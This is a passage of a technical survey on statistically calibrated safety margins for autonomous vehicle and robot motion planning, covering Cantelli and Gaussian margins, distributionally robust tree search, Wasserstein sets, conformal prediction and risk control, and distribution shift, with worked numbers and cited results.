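Suppose the vehicle passes the container, and the planner estimates the sideways gap between them as d metres. The estimate is too large by a random error X, so the true gap is d − X, and the vehicle hits the container if X is at least d. A chance constraint limits the probability of this at every time step:

P(X ≥ d) ≤ δ.

The limit δ applies to one time step, whereas the risk limit θ covers a whole decision, encounter or hour.

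For Gaussian errors with mean zero, the margin at δ = 0.01 is again 2.33σ, so with σ = 0.2 metres the vehicle needs an estimated gap of 0.47 metres. This σ has to cover errors in the positions of both the vehicle and the container. If these errors are uncorrelated, their variances add, so standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.16 metres combine to 0.2 metres. If both errors come from the same badly calibrated camera, σ can be as high as 0.28 metres.

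Renganathan, Shames and Summers (2020), in *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints*, warn that perception errors often don't fit a Gaussian distribution. The danger comes from rare large errors. Suppose 95% of the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the other 5%, in which the detector has drawn its box around the wrong edge, have one of 0.78 metres. Together they have σ = 0.2, as before. The margin of 0.47 metres then carries a risk of 1.4%, only slightly over the limit. The Gaussian assumption is more dangerous when the limit is stricter. For δ = 0.01%, the Gaussian margin is 0.74 metres and the true risk is 0.85%, 85 times the limit.

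### Every distribution with the same mean and variance

Cantelli's inequality gives a margin without assuming a shape. Let X have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let b be any positive number. The ratio (X + b)²/(d + b)² is never negative and is at least 1 whenever X reaches d. As with the bound np/k for false alarms, the probability that X reaches d therefore can't exceed the ratio's expected value:

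P(X ≥ d) ≤ (σ² + b²)/(d + b)².

The right-hand side is smallest at b = σ²/d, which gives

P(X ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + d²).

The planner needs this to be at most δ. Solving for d gives the margin

d ≥ σ·√((1 − δ)/δ).

At δ = 0.01 the square root is 9.95, so with σ = 0.2 metres the vehicle needs a margin of 1.99 metres instead of 0.47. The larger margin is distributionally robust, meaning it holds for every distribution in a stated set, here all those with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

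No smaller margin would hold for the whole set. For example, a sensor might report the gap 2 centimetres too short in 99% of cases and 1.99 metres too long in the remaining 1%. Its errors have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and they reach 1.99 metres exactly as often as the inequality allows. A real sensor could behave a little like this if its laser pulses occasionally passed through a window and reflected off the wall behind it.

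### A tree search with built-in margins

Renganathan, Shames and Summers built this margin into a path planner for robots. Its inputs are a map with obstacles drawn as convex polygons, a goal region, a linear model of how the robot moves, and a limit δ. The planner also needs the means and variances of the starting position, the disturbances to the robot's motion and the sensor noise, but not their distributions.

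The planner extends RRT*, a standard algorithm that searches a map by growing a tree of possible paths from the starting position. It repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random point on the map and finds the nearest node of the tree.
2. It simulates the drive from that node towards the point. A feedback controller steers by the estimates of a Kalman filter, which combines the predicted position with the noisy measurement and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller variance.
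3. It calculates the mean and variance of the robot's position at each time step.
4. It checks each step against each obstacle. The mean position must lie beyond at least one edge of the polygon by the full margin, and the straight line between consecutive mean positions must not cross an obstacle.
5. If every check succeeds, it connects the new point to the tree by the cheapest safe route and redirects existing branches through the new node where that makes them cheaper.

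The search ends when a branch reaches the goal. The planner can do this before the robot moves because a Kalman filter's variance depends on the noise variances in its inputs, not on the measured values. For the same reason, fog does not widen the margin unless someone raises the noise variance.

In simulation, a robot modelled as a point mass had to navigate between obstacles with a risk limit of δ = 5%, which gives a robust margin of 4.36σ and a Gaussian one of 1.64σ. The planner grew three trees of 1,200 nodes. Without margins, branches ran right beside the obstacles. With Gaussian margins they kept more distance, and with robust margins the planner also rejected narrow gaps near the goal. The paper shows the trees as pictures and gives no collision counts, so its results show more cautious planning but not how much safety improved.

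In *Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control*, Renganathan, Safaoui and colleagues (2022) extended the planner to robots that steer like cars. They simulated 1,000 drives along a planned path, with a risk limit of 10% for the whole plan. When the noise was as large as the planner had assumed, no drive ended in collision, whether the noise was Gaussian or followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. By the rule of 3/n, the collision rate was below 0.3% with 95% confidence, less than a thirtieth of the limit.

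The group also planned a path for a car in an urban driving simulator, and 100 simulated drives with Gaussian noise stayed close to that path. In all these experiments the obstacles stood still at exactly known positions, so only the robot's own position was uncertain. When a vehicle overtakes a container, the uncertainty is mostly in the positions of other road users, since the vehicle knows its own position fairly well.

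### Dividing the risk among steps and obstacles

A plan fails if the vehicle hits any obstacle at any step, so its risk is at most the sum of the risks for all steps and obstacles (Boole's inequality). A planner can therefore divide the plan's risk limit into shares and check the risk from each obstacle at each step against its share.

Dividing a risk limit among time steps and obstacles greatly increases Cantelli's margin, which grows roughly as 1/√δ as the limit δ shrinks. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (Ekenberg, Renganathan and Olofsson, 2022) reports simulations with a total limit of 10% over 1,000 steps and ten obstacles. With equal shares, each obstacle had a limit of one in 100,000 at each step. This raises Cantelli's margin from 3σ to 316σ, while the Gaussian margin grows only from 1.28σ to 4.26σ. With σ = 0.2 metres, the robust planner would have to stay 63 metres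 away from every obstacle. The simulated robot's position was uncertain by only about a centimetre, but it still needed a margin of 3 metres on a map 50 metres wide.

Equal shares waste risk on distant obstacles. Ekenberg and colleagues turn the calculation round and start from the gap d that the path actually leaves. The smallest limit that this gap satisfies is

δ = 1/(1 + (d/σ)²).

Suppose σ is 0.2 metres and a path leaves gaps of 2, 10 and 40 metres to three obstacles at one step, where the risk limit is 1.2%. Dividing the limit equally allows 0.4% per obstacle, which requires a gap of 3.2 metres to each, so the planner rejects the path because the nearest obstacle is too close. Applying the formula to each gap instead gives 0.99%, 0.04% and 0.0025%, a total of 1.03%, so the planner can accept the path. Any unused part of the risk limit on one stretch of the path carries over to the next.

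Ekenberg and colleagues prove that their method accepts every path that equal shares accept, as well as some that equal shares reject. They averaged the results of 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 random points.

| Division of risk | Limit for the whole plan | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10% | 3,101 |
| Risk according to distance | 10% | 8,175 |
| Risk according to distance | 2% | 3,348 |

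The number of nodes indicates how much of the map the search explored. With the new division, the planner explored about as much at a limit of 2% as it had at 10% with equal shares. The sum in Boole's inequality is still too high when the same error persists from step to step, as when the detector misses a motorcycle in every frame. Ekenberg and colleagues suggest sharper inequalities, which would require knowing how errors at different steps occur together.

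### Margins that don't fit into a lane

Two 1.8-metre-wide cars centred in adjacent 3.5-metre lanes pass each other with a gap of 1.7 metres. Drivers do this routinely, but the robust margin of 1.99 metres would rule it out, and the margin grows further when the planner divides the risk limit among steps. Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023), in *RADIUS*, object that margins from a mean and a variance are overly conservative because they have to hold for every distribution with those values. One such distribution could come from a sensor whose error is almost always 2 centimetres but occasionally 2 metres.

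One way to reduce the margin is to shrink the set of possible error distributions using knowledge of their shape. Many error distributions have a single peak, so errors become steadily rarer with distance from the most common value. If the distribution is also symmetrical, an inequality that Gauss published in 1823 more than halves the margin at δ = 1%. If it has a single peak but is not symmetrical, a one-sided version of the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality applies. With σ = 0.2 metres, the margins are as follows.

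| What the planner assumes about the errors | Margin at δ = 1% (metres) | Margin at δ = 0.01% (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Single peak and symmetrical | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| Single peak | 1.32 | 13.3 |
| Only mean and standard deviation | 1.99 | 20.0 |

If we assume the error distribution has a single peak, the two cars can pass each other at a risk limit of 1% but not at 0.01%, because such a distribution may still have long tails. The assumption also excludes some of the errors that matter most. For example, if a detector sometimes measures the wall behind the container, its errors have a second peak at the distance of the wall.

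Liu and colleagues instead bound the collision probability directly. Their planner, RADIUS, needs the probability density of each obstacle's position, meaning the probability per square metre. The collision probability is the total of this density over all positions in which the obstacle would touch the vehicle. If these positions cover 10 square metres and the density there is at most 0.0005 per square metre, the probability is at most 0.5%. RADIUS computes an upper bound with a closed formula that works for any twice-differentiable density. Before the drive, it computes the areas that the vehicle could cover in a family of manoeuvres, each of which ends with braking to a stop. During the drive, it picks a manoeuvre whose bound is below the limit.

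The bound covers whole time intervals, whereas the tree search applies its margin only at separate instants. Between those instants, the search checks only that the line between the mean positions is clear, without a margin. Two cars approaching each other at a combined 25 metres per second come 5 metres closer in a 0.2-second time step.

Liu and colleagues report that RADIUS consistently outperformed other planners, including one with Cantelli margins, in a variety of simulated driving scenarios, and they also demonstrated it on hardware. It does this by assuming more than the Cantelli planner does. Engineers have to supply the density, and if they supply a Gaussian one for the mixed errors described above, the bound will be too low. RADIUS also assumes that the vehicle senses every obstacle it could reach during the plan. If the vehicle and the others drive at up to 15 metres per second,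 and planning and driving together take 6 seconds, it must sense every obstacle within a radius of more than 180 metres. Cao and colleagues found that detectors overlook many objects at such distances, and RADIUS has no density for an object that the detector missed.

### Distributions close to the data

The sensor with the rare 2-metre error stays in the set of distributions however many recordings contradict it, because it has the right mean and variance. A planner can exclude it by allowing only distributions close to the recorded data. The Wasserstein distance measures this closeness as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves.

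Suppose five recordings place the vehicle 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0 metres from an obstacle. Each counts for 20% of the probability, and none is a collision. The planner considers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 metres of the recorded one. To find the highest collision probability among them, it moves probability into the obstacle from the nearest recordings first, because they have the least distance to cover. Moving the nearest recording uses 20% × 0.2 = 0.04 of the 0.1 metres, which leaves 0.06 metres, enough to move 12% of the probability over the 0.5 metres from the second recording. The collision probability is therefore at most 32%. With more recordings, the planner can use a smaller Wasserstein distance, and the bound approaches the true probability.

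Gracia, Ho and colleagues use this check in a tree search in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026). They construct an "ambiguity tube", a sequence of such sets with one for each time step. A controller pulls the robot back towards its planned path, and because the robot's motion is linear, its deviations develop the same way on any path. The planner can therefore learn the tube once, before the drive, and shift it along any path. They build sets from data at 20 time steps and calculate how far the distribution can drift between those steps. The sets jointly contain the true distributions with 99.9% confidence.

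The tube was compared with two planners that use only the mean and variance. Each had up to 300 seconds to find a path in each of 100 runs. The table gives the share of successful runs and the average planning time for the tube.

| Map | Noise | Mean and variance, equal shares | Mean and variance, allocated risk | Ambiguity tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 100% (4.5 s) |
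| Passage of width 0.3 | Gaussian | 0% | 0% | 100% (24 s) |
| Passage of width 0.18 | Gaussian | 0% | 0% | 97% (84 s) |
| Passage of width 0.5 | Not Gaussian | 0% | 0% | 100% (28 s) |
| Random obstacles | Not Gaussian | 3% | 9% | 76% (14 s) |

In simulated drives, 99% to 100% of the paths the tube planner found succeeded. The paper gives the required probability of safety as 0.01, which only makes sense as a collision limit of 1%. On easy maps the planner with equal shares was far faster, taking about 0.01 seconds. A simplified tube check, which only tests whether a circle around the planned position touches an obstacle, was just as fast on those maps and took 0.28 seconds in the passage of width 0.3. A car could use the simplified check, but not a planner that takes 24 seconds to find a path.

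The narrow margins also depend on a lenient risk limit. Moving a share δ of the probability over a distance d takes δ·d of work, and sets of radius ε allow up to ε of work, so the vehicle has to stay ε/δ away from even the most extreme recording. With ε = 1 millimetre, that is 10 centimetres at δ = 1%. At δ = one in 100,000 it is 100 metres, more than the 63 metres from Cantelli's inequality, unless the planner also uses a known largest error. Gracia and colleagues set a separate limit for each step instead of dividing one limit across the whole path.

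The uncertainty comes from disturbances to the robot's motion, and the obstacles' positions are known exactly. Engineers could build the same sets from perception errors, but the experiments used 100 million simulated trajectories. A test car that recorded one independent error a minute would need 190 years to collect that many errors.

### When the mean and variance are themselves estimates

Cantelli's inequality requires the true mean and variance, but a planner only has estimates. Moderately underestimating σ does limited harm. If the planner assumes σ = 0.2 metres and the true value is 0.3, the margin of 1.99 metres guarantees a risk of at most 2.2% instead of 1%. The guaranteed risk grows by at most the square of the ratio between the true and the assumed σ. A Gaussian margin is much more sensitive. With the same mistake and truly Gaussian errors, the risk rises from 1% to 6%, and if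 the limit is one in 100,000, the risk rises to about 220 times the limit.

The robust margin also fails when the mistakes are larger. Renganathan and colleagues also simulated drives in which the noise variance was 10,000 times what the planner had assumed. Of 1,000 drives, 495 ended in a collision with Gaussian noise and 551 with Laplace noise. The heavier tails of the Laplace noise added 56 collisions, so nearly all the collisions came from the understated variance. At 100,000 times the assumed variance, every drive ended in a collision. Renganathan and colleagues also note that their Kalman filter only approximates the true mean and variance when motion is nonlinear and noise is non-Gaussian, yet the planner treats its estimates as exact.

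Estimates from recordings fail in a more dangerous way, because the rare errors that dominate the variance may not appear in the data. The earlier sensor is 1.99 metres out in 1% of cases, so there is a 37% chance that 100 recordings contain no large error. The engineers then see only errors of 2 centimetres, calculate a standard deviation of zero, and conclude that the vehicle needs no margin. If the limit is 0.1%, the true risk of 1% is ten times too high.

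Engineers can underestimate the variance if their recordings miss a rare, large error. More recordings make this less likely but can't rule it out. If one recording in 10,000 has an error of 100 metres, the standard deviation rises from 0.2 metres to about 1, but a sample of 1,000 recordings has about a 90% chance of missing that error. Engineers can derive an upper limit on the variance from data only if they also know a limit on the largest possible error. Gracia and colleagues also need such a limit, and assume that the range of the disturbances is known.

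## Safety margins calibrated on recorded perception errors

A variance estimated from recordings is too small if the recordings contain none of the rare, large errors. Conformal prediction instead takes one of the largest recorded errors as the margin. If there are too few recordings for the chosen risk limit, the margin is infinite and the vehicle waits.

### From recorded errors to a margin

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, uses separate recordings for training the detector and for measuring its errors, because detectors tend to do better on scenes from their own training. To find a margin for the positions of other vehicles, engineers take these steps:

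1. They choose α, the accepted probability that the margin is too small.
2. They record n encounters that played no part in the training and measure how far the detected position is from the true one in each.
3. They sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. They multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up, and take the error at that rank as the margin.
5. On the road, the planner enlarges every detected obstacle by this margin on all sides.

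With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the planner treats every obstacle as 0.8 metres larger on each side, although nine recorded errors were larger.

The proof extends the earlier argument about the largest of 99 errors to other ranks. If the 999 recorded errors and the next one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take each of the 1,000 ranks. If it exceeds the 990th smallest recorded error, at least 990 errors are smaller, so its rank is 991 or higher. There are ten such ranks, so the probability is at most 1%. In general, if k is the rank from step 4, the new error exceeds the margin with a probability of at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at most α.

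Step 4 fails when the rank is larger than n, which happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1). With 98 recordings and α = 1%, for example, 99 × 0.99 = 98.01 rounds up to 99, and there is no 99th error. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2025), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, set the margin to infinity in such cases. A limit of one in a million therefore requires 999,999 recordings for the margin to be finite. Even then, the margin is the largest error recorded, so a single measurement that is 100 metres out would keep the vehicle behind the container indefinitely.

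### An average over recordings and situations

The 1% failure rate is an average over many repetitions of the entire procedure, in which engineers each time record 999 new encounters, calculate a new margin and test it on one further encounter. A manufacturer would calibrate once and use the same margin for years. That margin's true failure rate may be above or below 1%, depending on which encounters the engineers happened to record. With 999 recordings, it exceeds 1.9% in about one calibration out of 100. If the engineers set the margin at the 997th smallest error instead of the 990th, they can have more than 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%.

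The guarantee also averages over situations, so it may not hold on a particular night or at a particular junction. If 5% of encounters take place at night, the margin could be too small in 20% of those and still meet the 1% limit overall, provided it is always large enough by day.

No statistical method can remove this limitation completely. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that coverage, the probability that the margin is large enough, cannot be guaranteed for each individual situation if the data may follow any continuous distribution. Distance, brightness and viewing angle vary continuously, so a new situation never exactly matches a recorded one. The recordings therefore can't rule out enormous errors in that situation, and only an infinite margin would be sure to suffice.

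Calibrating the margins separately for day and night requires at least 99 recordings of each at α = 1%, and the guarantee still holds only on average within each group.

A margin can also vary with the detector's own estimate of its uncertainty. Li and colleagues do this for a car that follows another using two cameras. Several neural networks estimate the distance, and together they supply a standard deviation σ. The engineers divide each recorded error by its σ and take the ratio at the conformal rank. If that ratio is 3, the margin is 3 metres in clear weather, when σ is 1 metre, and 12 metres in fog, when σ is 4 metres. The guarantee still holds only on average. If the networks are overconfident at night, the margin will often be too small then, and better results by day will offset this in the average.

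Li and colleagues calculate the relative speed of the car in front from its distances in two successive images. Both distances have to be within their margins, so the guaranteed probability falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. The speed is also much less certain than the distances. If each distance is accurate to within 1 metre and the images are half a second apart, the relative speed may be wrong by up to 4 metres per second, which adds 9 metres to the required gap in the earlier RSS example. They plan more optimistically than RSS because they assume that the car in front keeps its speed. They tested the controller in a driving simulator.

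### A bound for every position

A controller has only an estimate of the car's position and needs to know how far away the true position may be. Calibration at one true position bounds the estimate's error only when the car is there. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, therefore calibrate at every point of a grid that covers all the states the car can reach, and use the largest resulting margin. For states between grid points, they add an allowance that grows with the grid spacing and with how sharply the sensor readings and the neural network's output can change. The resulting bound holds wherever the car is, but only on average over conditions that the grid does not include, such as rain.

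Yang and colleagues use this bound in a measurement-robust control barrier function, the method of Dean and colleagues. The controller calculates each new command before the car can leave the region that the last command allowed for.

The experiment simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. A neural network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 LiDAR rays, with random noise added to every ray. The network was trained on 400,000 data points, and calibration used another 12,500. With α = 25%, the error bound was 0.34, which combines position error in metres and heading error in a single number. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car stayed safe in 93% of runs, compared with 16% when the controller treated the network's estimate as exact.

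The theorem guarantees safety between two successive commands with a probability of 75%, and over m commands with a probability of 0.75^m, which is about 6% after ten commands. In the experiment, the chosen settings and the car's top speed require a new command about every 0.007 seconds, so the guaranteed probability for a whole run is practically zero, far below the 93% achieved. The car did better than the guarantee because an error larger than the bound seldom leads to a collision, and because the largest margin on the grid is more than most positions need.

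### How large the error is, not only how often

An error that exceeds the margin by 5 centimetres counts as one failure, and so does one that exceeds it by 5 metres. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction from the frequency of failures to the average of a loss, a number that measures how bad each outcome is. The loss must lie between 0 and a known maximum B, and it must never increase when the margin λ grows. Engineers then use the smallest margin for which

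(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss in the i-th recording. Suppose the loss is the number of metres by which an error exceeds the margin, with a maximum of 5, and the average may be at most 1 centimetre. With 999 recordings, the sum in brackets may reach 10 metres. B takes up 5 of them, so the recorded excesses may total 5 metres. If the loss is simply 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the formula allows nine failures at α = 1% and gives the 990th smallest error again.

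The proof compares this margin with the one engineers could choose if they already knew the next loss, which is the smallest margin at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. That margin does not depend on the order of the encounters, so if the encounters are exchangeable, the expected loss in the next one equals the expected average, which is at most α. The engineers don't know the next loss and use its maximum B instead, which can only make the margin larger. A larger margin never increases the loss, so the expected loss stays at or below α. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the exchangeability step from this last step, so that other researchers can replace the last step when a larger margin can increase the loss.

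In driving, a larger margin can make things worse, because a vehicle that keeps further from the container moves closer to oncoming traffic. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which adjusts how a system chooses its actions, notes that the expected loss need not fall steadily as the choice becomes more cautious. When it does not, the guarantee can fail completely. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the expected value of some such losses is arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever α the engineers chose.

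*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives the formula for one remedy, which replaces the loss at each margin with the highest loss at that margin or any larger one. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative. If a margin of 2 metres would push the vehicle into the path of an oncoming car, the resulting loss also counts against a harmless margin of half a metre, and perhaps no margin satisfies the limit. The problem disappears if the planner uses the margin only to decide whether to pull out, because a larger margin then only makes the vehicle wait more often, and waiting behind the container is safe.

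An average loss can still hide rare disasters behind many harmless outcomes. Eom and Ersal therefore limit a spectral risk, which gives bad outcomes more weight. Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, define the spectral risk of a loss Z as

ρ(Z) = ∫ φ(v) · F⁻¹(v) dv, with v running from 0 to 1.

Here F⁻¹(v) is the loss that a share v of outcomes does not exceed, so F⁻¹(0.9) separates the worst 10% from the rest. The weights φ(v) are never negative, never decrease as v grows, and integrate to 1. The best-known example is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level 0.9 it is the average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes, because it gives those outcomes a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0.

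Suppose that out of 100 errors, 90 are 0.2 metres, nine are 1 metre and one is 3 metres. A margin of 0.2 metres is too small in 10% of cases. The CVaR of the worst 10% is the average of the ten largest errors, (9 × 1 + 3)/10 = 1.2 metres, so a planner that limits it needs a margin six times as large. This margin is too small in 1% of cases.

Eom and Ersal multiply each recorded loss by the weight for its rank and apply the conformal formula to the weighted average. The formula replaces the unknown next loss with the maximum loss B, multiplied by the largest weight. The proof assumes that the distribution of the losses, which determines their ranks, is known exactly. In practice, they estimate it from separate recordings, so the guarantee is no longer exact. They used 100 such recordings and found no meaningful improvement with 1,000.

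The method was tested on a simulated vehicle whose estimates of obstacle positions had a systematic error that the planner was not given. With two stationary obstacles, the estimates were on average 1 metre off in both directions. From 1,000 recordings, the method calculated a margin of 2.25 metres for the CVaR at level 0.9, and the vehicle avoided both obstacles. A comparison planner, which calculated the same risk measure from 100 samples of the faulty estimates, drove into the obstacles. Most of the 2.25 metres compensates for the systematic error. If engineers noticed this error and subtracted it from the estimates, they would need a margin of roughly 1.1 metres.

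In another test, an obstacle moved towards the vehicle and the predictions of its path were half a metre off in both directions.

| 1,000 simulated drives | Comparison planner | Conformal spectral risk control |
|---|---|---|
| Drives without a collision | 67.5% | 100% |
| Drives that broke the risk limit at least once | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Average computing time per plan | 105 ms | 50 ms |

The planner is faster because it calculates the margins before the drive. Eom and Ersal attribute the remaining 6% to the guarantee being an average over all obstacle paths, whereas the table checks each path separately.

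### Objects that the detector missed

None of these margins protects a pedestrian whom the detector missed, because there is no box to enlarge. Calibration can hide this problem, because engineers can measure position errors only for objects that were detected. If they leave out encounters with missed objects, their 1% covers only detected objects.

The calibration can include missed cars by recording each miss as an infinite error. Suppose the detector overlooked the oncoming car in 5 of 999 encounters. The 990th smallest error, which sets the margin, is still finite, and the nine larger errors come from the five misses and four detected cars. With ten misses, the 990th smallest error is infinite, so the vehicle never pulls out. A detector that misses more than about 1% of oncoming cars therefore cannot support an α of 1%, however precisely it locates the others.

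A planner can use an occupancy score for every grid cell instead of a detector's yes-or-no output. A network's confidence in a pedestrian may be too low to produce a box, but the pedestrian's cells may still score 0.03, where an empty road would typically score 0.001. A planner that treats every cell scoring at least 0.03 as occupied will not drive there. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes how conformal risk control sets such a threshold for image segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. The method limits the average share of an object's pixels that score below the threshold. The threshold should be the highest one that satisfies this limit, but the paper's formula selects the lowest, which would mark every pixel as part of the object.

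For driving, the average share of missed cells is the wrong loss. If a street scene has 400 occupied cells and a pedestrian fills four of them, a planner that misses only the pedestrian every time has a loss of just 1%. The loss should be 1 whenever the planner treats any occupied cell as free, and 0 otherwise. This is much stricter, because the threshold has to be low enough to catch the least visible occupied cell in nearly every scene. A lower threshold also leaves the vehicle fewer chances to manoeuvre. Suppose the threshold is 0.03 and 2% of empty cells reach that score. An oncoming lane five cells wide and 60 cells long would then contain six phantom obstacles on average, and the vehicle would almost never find it clear.

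### Calibrating whole rooms in Perceive with Confidence

A group mainly at Princeton University developed a method that covers all the obstacles in a scene at once and tested it on a four-legged robot. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Perceive With Confidence* for detectors that draw boxes, and Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) extended it to maps of occupied space in a paper with the same title.

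The method also solves a problem that arises when a planner uses a calibrated margin. If engineers record errors while the robot drives without a margin and then add one, the robot takes wider paths around the obstacles and sees them from other angles and distances, where the detector may do worse. The recorded errors no longer represent the errors on the new paths, so the guarantee no longer holds. Repeating the calibration does not help, because each new margin changes the paths again.

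Mei and colleagues therefore calibrate for every path at once. They choose a fixed set of positions and speeds from which the planner builds its paths, and record the detector's output from each. A room's score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every visible part of every obstacle from all these viewpoints. If the detector misses a chair from even one viewpoint, the other boxes must grow until they reach it, so the room gets a very high score. They then apply the conformal rank to the rooms' scores. The resulting margin is large enough in a new room with the chosen probability, whichever path the planner takes between the sampled viewpoints.

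The margin is large because each room is scored by its worst viewpoint, but the planner can reduce it while driving. A correct margin covers the obstacles from all viewpoints, so any cell that appears free in one view is free. The planner can therefore combine the free areas from successive views, and the space it can use grows quickly. This would be dangerous with an ordinary margin that is correct in 99% of views, because an error in any one view would stay on the map. The planner treats areas the robot has not yet seen as unknown and never lets the robot enter a state from which it could not avoid a collision.

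The group simulated 400 rooms of 8 by 8 metres, with one to five chairs each, and allowed a failure in 15% of rooms. They chose the rank so that this limit holds with 99% confidence. The resulting margin was 0.75 metres, compared with only 0.05 metres when they calibrated on the average over viewpoints instead of the worst one. They tested both margins in 100 new rooms with two versions of the planner, one of which put ten times as much weight on getting closer to the goal.

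| Margin and planner | Rooms with a collision | Rooms where part of an obstacle counted as free space |
|---|---|---|
| Average viewpoint, normal planner | 14% | 54% |
| Average viewpoint, goal weighted tenfold | 2% | 64% |
| Worst viewpoint, normal planner | 0% | 0% |
| Worst viewpoint, goal weighted tenfold | 0% | 2% |

With the margin for the average viewpoint, the rate of perception errors was several times the 15% limit, although few of these errors led to a collision. When a single chair stood directly between the robot and its goal, the collision rate also exceeded the limit.

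At an average speed of 0.4 metres per second, the real robot collided in 3 of 30 rooms with the worst-viewpoint margin, within the 15% limit, and in 15 of 30 with the average-viewpoint margin. According to the paper, the method reduced perception errors by 93.3% from a baseline that had them in every room. That leaves errors in two rooms, so at least one of the three collisions must have had another cause. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot collided in 3 of 15 rooms. This 20% rate is above the limit, but a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would collide in at least three rooms in about 40% of such tests. The robot reached its goal in only 53% of the fast runs. The group had calibrated the margin entirely in simulation and relied on depth measurements, which differ less between simulation and reality than camera images do.

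Boxes waste space around chairs that stand at an angle. When the group rotated the chairs at random, the box margin rose to 1.10 metres, and the robot often got stuck. They replaced the box detector with a network that estimates the distance from each point to the nearest surface, and counted a point as occupied if this estimate was below a threshold. They calibrated the threshold in the same way, on 300 rooms. In simulation, the robot then reached its goal more often, by 46% according to the abstract and 40% according to the results section. Collisions remained within the limit.

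Applying this method to a car would require far more data. Each room counts as one sample, however many viewpoints the engineers record in it. If each junction replaces a room as one sample, a limit of one failure in a million junctions requires recordings from 999,999 junctions, with the true position of every object from every viewpoint. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles. Mei and colleagues leave moving road users, and labels such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", to future work.

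### A separate limit for missed hazards

Engineers can also bound the risks from misses and position errors separately, then add them. If the detector missed 2 oncoming cars in 999 encounters, the upper limit on its miss rate is 0.63% with 95% confidence. With a risk limit θ of 1% per encounter, this leaves 0.37% for cars that the detector finds but places too far away.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) applies such a limit to a robot that looks for hazards several times as it approaches them. A model that processes images and text identifies areas to avoid, such as the floor around a warning sign. Repeated looks reduce the risk of missing a hazard, but a model that misses a sign once is likely to miss it again. The method therefore reserves part of the permitted risk for hazards that the model may never recognise.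 For all others, it uses a cautious estimate of the detection probability at each distance.

Ravichandran and colleagues allowed a total risk of 10% per trajectory and reserved a third of it, 3.3%, for unrecognisable hazards. In their image test, the model identified areas to avoid in 85% of cases. As a simplified example, if misses are independent, two looks miss a hazard in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases, which fits within the remaining 6.7%. The 10% limit then holds only if unrecognisable hazards add no more than 3.3%, which the robot cannot check while driving.

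Additional looks also take time. The model needed 4.1 seconds per image, during which a car at 10 metres per second would cover 41 metres. Production detectors are much faster, but they tend to repeat the same errors in successive frames.

When its normal controller was steering towards a hazard, the simulated robot avoided it in 28 of 30 attempts. A real Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, did so in 13 of 15 laboratory attempts, a failure rate of 13%. Those 15 attempts were five repetitions of each of three tasks, too few to confirm or refute a 10% limit on the failure rate.

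## What happens when the road differs from the calibration data

A conformal margin designed to be too small in 1% of encounters can be relied on to achieve that rate only on roads like those where engineers recorded the errors used to calibrate it. If driving conditions differ from those in the recordings (a distribution shift), the recorded errors and the next error are no longer exchangeable, so the proof no longer applies. The vehicle still uses the same margin. How much protection it loses depends on the size of the shift, and the possible remedies depend on the cause.

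### Four causes

Weather and location change how often each situation occurs. Suppose a margin is too small in 0.2% of encounters by day and in 16% at night. If 5% of the recordings come from the night, the overall rate is 0.99%, just within a limit of 1%. In a northern winter, where 30% of encounters might be in the dark, the rate is 4.9%, although the detector works as before. The worst case over the listed situations is unaffected by this kind of shift. Like the margin, though, it fails if the weather also changes the errors within a situation, as snow on the lens does.

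New sensors or software change the perception errors in every situation. After a software update, developers can replay the old camera and LiDAR recordings through the new detector and calculate a new margin without more driving. After they replace the camera, they need new recordings, because the old images don't show what the new camera would have captured.

The planner's behaviour changes how other people react. If a vehicle leaves larger gaps at crossings, pedestrians who used to wait may step out in front of it. Replaying old recordings doesn't help, because the people in them reacted to the old planner. A version of this problem occurs even with stationary obstacles. In Mei and colleagues' work, a new margin changed the robot's viewpoints.

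The last cause is deliberate attack. Researchers have repeatedly misled detectors by altering objects at the roadside or by sending false signals to a sensor. An attacker chooses the time and place, so error rates from ordinary driving don't indicate how the vehicle will perform under attack. Vehicles in one fleet usually run the same software, so a trick that works on one may work on all. Recordings of past attacks are of limited use for calibration, since the next attacker can design an attack to get around the resulting margin.

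### What a guarantee loses

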